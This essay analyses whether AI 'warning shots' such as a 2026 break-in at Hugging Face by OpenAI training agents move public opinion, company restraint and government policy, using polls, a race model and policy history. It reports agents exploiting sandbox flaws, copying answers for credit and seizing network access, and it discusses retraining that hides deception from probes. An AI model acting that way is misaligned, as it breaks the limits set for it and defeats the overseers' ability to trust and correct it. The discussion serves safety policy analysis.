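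Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID to make much the same point. Biosecurity experts had warned for years that a laboratory might accidentally release a dangerous virus. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID began that way. The possibility alone seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but as of August 2025 such research continued around the world largely without restriction. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Prepared people can use a shock, but they use it to pursue goals they already had.

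Rob Bensinger thinks a shock might make things worse. He says it can increase people's fear but not their understanding of what to do. The places with the most careful developers may well adopt the strictest rules, which would hold those developers back while reckless ones continue elsewhere.

Political consultants have run a rough test of some of this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages about AI as they listened. In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which had "a sizable persuasive effect". Catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering. Most participants had never heard of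 the attack, and many were horrified.

Engagious was looking for a message that would build support for safety rules. It changed other parts of the script at the same time and mentions no comparison group in its summary, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect. It does suggest Elmore is right that the event was not enough on its own, since most of these people had missed the biggest AI story of the year. But they needed only a short explanation, not years of groundwork. And in July, participants had supported specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may support some caution without accepting the whole warning.

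### Did public opinion move?

Several American polls allow a comparison before and after July 21, though few of them repeated exactly the same question:

- **Pace.** Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) comes from a survey that let people answer "too quickly", "too slowly", "at about the right pace" or "not sure". YouGov (2026) offered nearly the same choices in a poll for *The Economist* that began four days after OpenAI's announcement. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an earlier poll from the same series. An October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, asked about AI's pace too, as Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).
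- **Harm.** The pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) has the March result, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the one from September.
- **Ethics.** *The Economist* and YouGov also asked about AI and ethical decisions in both periods. Weimer covers the earlier poll in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026).

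| Answer | Before July 21, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly, or too fast | 63% in February (Pew Research Center), 71% in May (Tech Newsday) | 63% on July 25–27 (YouGov), 64% in October (Bull) |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% in March (Bloomberg Government) | 53% in September (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI can't make ethical decisions, or people don't trust it to | About 75% on May 29–June 1 (Weimer) | 73% on July 25–27 (YouGov) |

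None of these figures rose. *The Economist*'s figure fell from 71% to 63%, which is more than the margin of error, but the wording may have changed between the two polls.

Polls from before and after the attack don't show whether it made people more afraid of extinction. Between May 29 and June 3, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These results aren't directly comparable, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily be concerned about it without thinking it likely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting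 on their own to harm people, and a Politico poll that month found that most believed AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Neither has a matching result from before July. Even a real increase could not be attributed to the attack, because by September the industry's own leaders were also calling for restraint.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from two surveys, the second of which ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's announcement. Asking those questions again would allow a better comparison, because any change in the answers would be much easier to date.

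So far, no measured shift in opinion can be tied to the attack. This may be partly because many people never heard of it and most Americans already favoured caution. In September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, another 47% wanted them to slow down, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Few people seem to care enough to act on these views. In June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans call AI the single most important problem soon after the leak. To match that, a real leak would have to more than triple the June figure, and the attack doesn't seem to have come close, despite weeks of headlines.

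### Eight conditions for a successful warning

The LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* breaks the problem into eight conditions. It grades several possible disasters, including an AI-caused pandemic, against seven of them. It leaves out the eighth, whether a response is available, because that depends more on policy work than on the event. The table's last column applies the same conditions to the Hugging Face attack, which the post does not grade.

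| Condition | AI-caused pandemic, according to the post | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | Plausible, since AI already helps more people to develop pathogens | Met. It happened |
| Timely: it comes early enough for prevention | Doubtful. Coping with the disease could use up the time while AI work continues | Uncertain. Developers could still stop the agents, but nobody knows how long that will last |
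| Visceral: it makes an impression | Met | Mostly not met. Nobody died or lost a service they relied on |
| Sudden: it happens fast enough to be a moment | Met | Met. The break-in took three days and the story broke within ten |
| Unexpected: it surprises its audience | Met | Met for most of the public, less so for specialists who had predicted it |
| Attributed: people see that AI caused it | The first major problem. Scientists still dispute where COVID came from | Met. The victim blamed an AI agent and OpenAI confirmed it |
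| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Doubtful. AI would help to fight the disease and look more necessary | Mixed. Some people wanted a ban and others wanted more open AI |
| Response available: a worked-out policy has well-placed advocates | Not graded | Met for reporting and audits. Not met for a pause, which governments had no tools to run |

Everybody would feel the effects of a pandemic, but it might be impossible to show that AI had played a part. By contrast, OpenAI's records show in detail what its agents did, though hardly anyone outside the industry felt the effects.

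Whether people feel an attack's effects seems to matter a great deal. The post compares two cyberattacks. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians was more sophisticated, but power returned within hours and few people outside the security world remember it. The Hugging Face attack is more like the Ukrainian case. The market crash that Hobbhahn and colleagues imagine would probably be a more effective warning, since millions of people would lose their jobs and trading records would show which program was responsible.

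Elmore's argument makes the condition about surprise harder to meet than it looks, because people have to understand an event well enough to see what it means, yet not have expected it. The safety researchers who best understood the Hugging Face attack had been predicting something like it for years, so they learned less from it than a focus group that had never heard of it.

### Reasons to expect a reaction

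In plenty of cases people have reacted strongly to a warning, although the sceptics mostly cite cases where they didn't. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which killed nobody directly, American regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, although rising costs had already discouraged utilities from building them. The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 harmed nobody in Germany, but within days the German government took its seven oldest reactors offline, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Germany decided to abandon a technology that supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in response to an accident on the other side of the world, so a disaster that AI plainly caused could sharply curtail AI research.

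But Germany also fits Elmore's argument. By the time of Fukushima, it had a strong, decades-old anti-nuclear movement and a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, which the government had weakened only months earlier, so a response was already prepared. Closing the reactors also didn't give anyone else a dangerous advantage, whereas the AI companies fear that stopping would.

The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that forecasters systematically underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, a mistake he calls sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent revolution. Forecasts of disaster can also lead people to prevent it. The Y2K bug, which threatened to crash computers at the start of the year 2000, did little damage, partly because companies and governments spent heavily on fixing it.

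This is a good reason to distrust any story in which nobody responds to an obvious danger. It applies less well when the danger is hard to see or the remedy is unknown. With Y2K, everyone knew the deadline and the fix, and each company protected itself by repairing its own software. Air traffic staff in Washington had thousands of near misses to learn from and still didn't prevent the collision of 2025. A misaligned AI that hides looks more like the Washington case than like Y2K.

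People may become cautious without any single disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that concern has grown steadily for more than 15 years and very fast since the start of 2026. It holds that most people do care but haven't been paying attention, so smaller events like the Hugging Face attack and open letters can add up to enough to persuade them. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, then hears five independent pieces of evidence, each only twice as likely if it is. Their estimate should rise to 24%. Evidence that isn't independent adds less. A fifth break-in during a cybersecurity test would add little to the first four, while a different kind of warning, such as a leaked memo about sabotage, would add more.

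The polls offer the essay some support. The share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, without any one event to explain it. But the added worry was largely about work, as the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Worry about jobs could still produce the political will to slow AI down, as the newsletter essay points out, but it might produce rules about layoffs instead.

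Another essay called *Warning shots*, on the EA Forum, doubts that the public can still reach a shared understanding of a warning, because political groups now get their picture of the world from different feeds. But the groups are closer on AI than one might expect. In late July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that it was advancing too quickly.

The newsletter essay's main argument is that politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating most things because their own lives were not at stake. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, so they should treat that risk like the threat of war once they understand it. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after 1945 both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete disarmament. They then built tens of thousands of warheads because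 neither trusted the other to disarm. One reader objected that most people change their beliefs in response to visceral events, not reasoning about the future, though vivid fiction might be visceral enough.

Some leaders of AI companies already believe the danger is real, and their companies are still racing.

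## Would a leading company give up its lead for safety?

A careful leading company can make a scenario end well even if every rival keeps racing, but only if it is willing to give up some of its lead for safety and the lead is large enough for that to help. In Karnofsky's stories, the fictional company Magma meets both conditions by assumption. OpenBrain has a two-month lead, and its executives would rather keep it. Real companies' promises, pauses and public appeals in 2026 bear on both conditions.

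### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace to do safety work, while the rival keeps its pace. After T months, the leader has lost (1 − f)T months of its lead. If a company with a two-month lead works at half its rival's pace, the rival catches up after four months. If the company stops altogether, the rival catches up after two.

A company's lead lasts much longer if its safety work takes few resources. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power needed at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If all of a company's safety work took a fifth of its resources, and progress slowed in proportion, a two-month lead would last ten months. Giving up the best model uses up the lead much faster. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's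 lead over DeepCent is gone about two months after the vote to slow down, which is roughly what the formula gives for a company that has almost stopped.

Real-world leads are short. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the leading models in April, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

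The formula probably overstates the leader's advantage, because a rival can also catch up by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. But each month of lead is worth more once AIs do the research, and Karnofsky's luckiest story relies on this. The leader must be able to trust those AIs, though, and a company can't trust them if it has just caught its best model sabotaging research.

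### A model of the race

How much safety would a company choose if it wanted both to win and to survive? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
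- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

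Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. It also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so this costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

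s = μ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If the formula gives a safety level above 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The optimistic stories most resemble the case where every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the runner-up. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. The runner-up gains by doing this if s − Δ, its chance of succeeding, is greater than s(1 − e), the value it places on the leader's attempt. This is true whenever s is above Δ/e, so a leader that chose a higher safety level would give the runner-up a reason to overtake it recklessly.

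For example, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader in this model wants to survive just as much in both cases, but a smaller lead limits how careful it can be.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the formulas with μ = 2.

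| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. Adding teams does too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and build trust.

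*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that disaster is least likely when no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, can tell when cutting corners on safety would help it win. This is a problem for scenarios that rely on leaks to make AI development safer. The newspaper article in *AI 2027* reveals both how capable Agent-4 is and the evidence that it is misaligned, and the news of its capabilities could make rivals hurry.

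The model can't show whether the second part would outweigh the first, because every team in it already knows exactly how dangerous its choices are and would learn nothing from a warning. Real companies disagree about the danger and race over many generations of AI models, not just one. The model is useful mainly for showing that good intentions at the leading company don't remove the pressure from the company behind.

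### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what rivals did.

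In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

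In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It had expected its capability thresholds to be clear, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, stronger models were out. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might never manage some of the safeguards alone. In a report, the research organisation RAND had called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

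The new policy still contains a conditional promise that closely resembles what the careful leader does in optimistic scenarios. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead". The company also promises to delay if every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs.

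Neither promise covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, as in *AI 2027*. If leads are as short as Amodei believes, the first promise may never apply. By November, according to Constantin, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. So the capability condition seems to be met already, but the lead condition apparently isn't.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in safety promises from AI labs. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers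 cited the February decision. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Anthropic's argument is coherent, and Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports it, since a team that stops lets the next team win the race. But any leader with a close rival could use the same argument at any time. OpenBrain's defenders make this argument to the Oversight Committee. Anthropic withdrew its promise before having to keep it, because it expected that doing so would become too burdensome. A story that relies on a company's written commitment to hold back therefore needs a reason why the company doesn't rewrite the commitment before having to keep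 it.

The original policy did have some effect. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and OpenAI's framework slowed one of its models in August 2026.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused all reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models were aligned.

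On August 7 OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Preliminary tests suggested that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which then required stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. OpenAI had written the rule itself in 2023, so companies can sometimes be held back by their own voluntary policies.

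The delay was short. On September 1, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first release Astra to a small group of organisations, which it declined to name. OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much. A spokesperson put the delay at "a certain number of weeks".

A complete two-week stop shortens a company's lead by half a month. OpenAI's pause presumably set it back less, because other work continued. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had a lead to give up. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as winning the race that September.

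OpenAI's agents had just taken control of part of the company's network, so even a company that cared only about itself would have stopped to fix the security holes. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), but it also said that the incident had made the work more urgent. The pause is therefore good evidence that a company will stop when its own systems are compromised, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a memo about two odd test results.

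No rival joined in. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. The article concluded that neither company was stopping.

Something similar happened in April with the roles reversed. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which was about as good at cyberattacks, to everyone, and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's restraint kept its own model out of the wrong hands, but only briefly delayed public access to a model with similar hacking abilities. Transformer reports that UK AISI found a way around OpenAI's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Altman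 suggested that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were "fear-based marketing".

### Asking for a speed limit

Companies have been much more willing to call for a general slowdown than to slow down alone. By August 2 the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. This committed them to little, since the letter did not call for anyone to slow down yet. In September Pachocki went further and said he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*).

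That month Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek cooperation on safety with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and has since begun working with outside evaluators in this way.

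Karpf noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, and Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the essay's supporters. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei was proposing a slower race while his own company was ahead and preparing to go public.

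Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, asks Congress for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

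Anthropic also announced several steps of its own, which Constantin describes:

- It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on improving future models.
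- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for detecting misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

The postponement is the best example so far of a leading company choosing to give up some of its lead, because no incident forced it. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, although Anthropic probably loses less than that because its other research continues. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one rival was openly speeding up in the way Amodei wants to limit.

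The 14-day wait is more modest. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic is willing to wait roughly a sixth to a quarter of that time on its own. With leads of a few months, a company that waited 90 days after every new model would soon fall behind rivals that didn't wait. The gap between the two waits roughly shows how much of the caution Amodei wants depends on other companies waiting too.

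Investors don't seem to have minded the announcements, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside the company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. According to The AI Daily Brief (2026), critics had made the same charge against the July letter.

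The charge is partly fair. A leader benefits from rules that slow the companies chasing it, and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. But Anthropic was asking for risk assessments long before it was the front-runner, and a rule that helps a company can still be a good one. The harder question for the optimistic stories is what the company will do if the law never comes. The evidence so far is a delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait.

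### Making the warning sign go away

A company that finds alarming behaviour in its best model can train the model until the behaviour stops, which sacrifices less of its lead than slowing down. OpenBrain does this with its model Agent-4 in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The evidence that worried the oversight committee disappears, but Agent-4's aims stay the same.

Suppose a probe detects deceptive thoughts, and the developers train the model to stop setting it off. The model may become more honest, or it may keep deceiving people in a way the probe can't detect. Both changes stop the alarms, so training rewards them equally. If the developers thought there was a 50% chance that retraining would fix the cause of the deception, they should still think so after the alarms stop, and they no longer have a working probe.

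After the hospital deaths in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, NeuroMorph's safety team investigates a recent fall in reward hacking, which means getting high scores by cheating. The team finds that much of the fall happened because the cheating had become harder to catch.

OpenAI's real incident shows the difference between a symptom and a cause. Axios reports that in one training run agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task. Better isolation would have kept such agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have learned that breaking in gets rewarded.

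OpenAI's August plan includes stronger isolation and monitoring to limit what an agent can do, and changes to the training rewards that are supposed to discourage cheating. A year without break-ins wouldn't show that the reward changes had worked, because isolation alone could prevent break-ins.

Developers can keep some tests out of training so that a model never learns to pass them. An outside evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company had trained a model until its warning system stopped flagging problems, then cited the lack of warnings as evidence of safety. Anthropic recommends that once AIs do much of the research behind a safety assessment, the people judging it consider that the AIs may have manipulated the evidence.

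All this takes time, while retraining seems to solve the problem immediately. Retraining also lets the company keep its fastest model, which OpenBrain has to give up in the slowdown ending. Executives under pressure have a strong incentive to believe the quick fix worked, so even a leader who sincerely wants to be careful could choose it and think the danger had passed.

### Developers who would rather race

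Most calls for pacing assume that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down together. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that the dilemma explains almost nothing about the problem. He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because some don't believe in the risks and some may not care. He imagined a person who would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time.

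He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring people who want to be at the frontier. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left AI development. This view is convenient for someone who works at Anthropic, since it implies that the company does no great harm by racing. But it is a claim about what other people want, so it can be partly checked against later events.

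Those events are mixed evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause would need all the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk in particular would never agree to one. Three months later Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. At least some of the people Karnofsky might have counted as eager racers now say they would like a slower race. But supporting a proposal is easy, and no other company matched OpenAI's pause in the summer.

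The disagreement matters because the two situations need different remedies. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to trust each other, such as inspections, but a company that prefers the race would refuse inspections, or agree to them and cheat.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that denies the danger, but it is easy to add one to their model. Suppose the runner-up thinks its AI will be safe whatever it does, and so takes no precautions. The leader then stays in front only if it keeps its safety level below Δ, the gap between them. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, even though the leader is just as responsible as before. In this case a warning shot would do the most good by convincing the runner-up, which is also the team least inclined to believe it.

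Karnofsky still sees a role for responsible companies. He wants them to invent safety measures so easy to adopt that even indifferent rivals use them, and to compete for staff who care about safety. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company doesn't need a lead to influence rivals this way, but it works only for measures that are easy to adopt, and shutting down a company's best model isn't one of them. For more burdensome measures, Karnofsky sees no way to bring the risk really low unless everyone has to follow the same rules, and only governments can impose those.

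## Would governments respond quickly enough and in the right way?

Governments in the optimistic scenarios act fast. In *AI 2027*, the memo leaks in October 2027, and a committee that includes government officials votes on Agent-4 that same month. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the President orders OpenBrain to terminate the model less than four weeks after the leak. Real governments had to decide how to respond to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and they have a much longer record of responding to disasters in other fields.

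### How a disaster becomes a law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden shock that pushes a neglected problem onto politicians' agendas. The idea owes a lot to John Kingdon, whose book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on more than 200 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon noticed that problems and solutions often develop separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while few politicians care, and problems may come and go before anyone has a proposal ready. A crisis or a change of government can briefly bring the two together, which he called a policy window. Hardly anyone can design a good law before attention moves on, so politicians tend to adopt a proposal that already exists.

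Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing the American response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a focusing event includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm later, even if nobody died. But he found that disasters change little unless an organised group is there to use them. Earthquakes led to more policy than hurricanes, largely because seismologists and engineers kept pressing Congress for research and better building standards, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

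If Kingdon and Birkland are right, how quickly a government responds to a disaster depends on whether somebody has already drafted a policy. That policy will suit the problem its drafters had in mind, which may not be the one the disaster revealed.

The American response to thalidomide fits this well. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world. It never went on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data. The *Washington Post* told her story on July 15, 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law 87 days later. Congress could move that fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill. His main aim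 was to lower drug prices, but his colleagues had badly weakened the bill by that summer, and the price measures never became law. The best-known provision that passed required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide was an effective sedative.

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, regulators could act without a new law because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every commercial reactor in the United States. It stopped issuing operating licences for about a year while it tightened the rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. But the industry had missed an easier chance to learn. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water.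 That reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

The Soviet government said nothing in public about the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986 until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. Five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency, including both superpowers, adopted a convention that obliges countries to tell each other quickly about accidents that could cross borders. The diplomats could start from guidelines the agency had published the year before. A convention on running reactors safely took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, with no inspectors or penalties. The last reactor at Chernobyl kept running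 until December 2000.

### Viruses and wars

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that shocks help, citing COVID-19 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they add that banning the riskiest virus research would have sacrificed little, since few researchers do this work and it has produced almost no benefit. They suspect that governments may now be in a worse position to act because the dispute about where COVID-19 came from has made the subject political.

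The American government had restricted this research more quickly before the pandemic. In the summer of 2014, its laboratories had a series of accidents involving anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody died. That October, the White House stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous, and the pause lasted until December 2017. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for the riskiest work. The accidents led to a pause in about four months, while the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions, took five years to have a similar effect. The government could act quickly in 2014 because it could withhold its own money and hardly anyone outside the field was fighting about the research yet.

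After September 11, Congress passed the Patriot Act in only 45 days, including surveillance powers the Justice Department had wanted for years. In March 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, a country largely unrelated to the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope even in this precedent. They argue that if politicians around the world already wanted to ban superintelligence, a modest AI disaster might give them the opportunity, even if a much weaker AI caused it.

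A shock could also speed up the race. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI companies could respond that the danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must be allowed to quickly build an AI that defends against pandemics. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia and its partners similarly concluded that the world needed more open AI for defence.

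### What officials did after July 21

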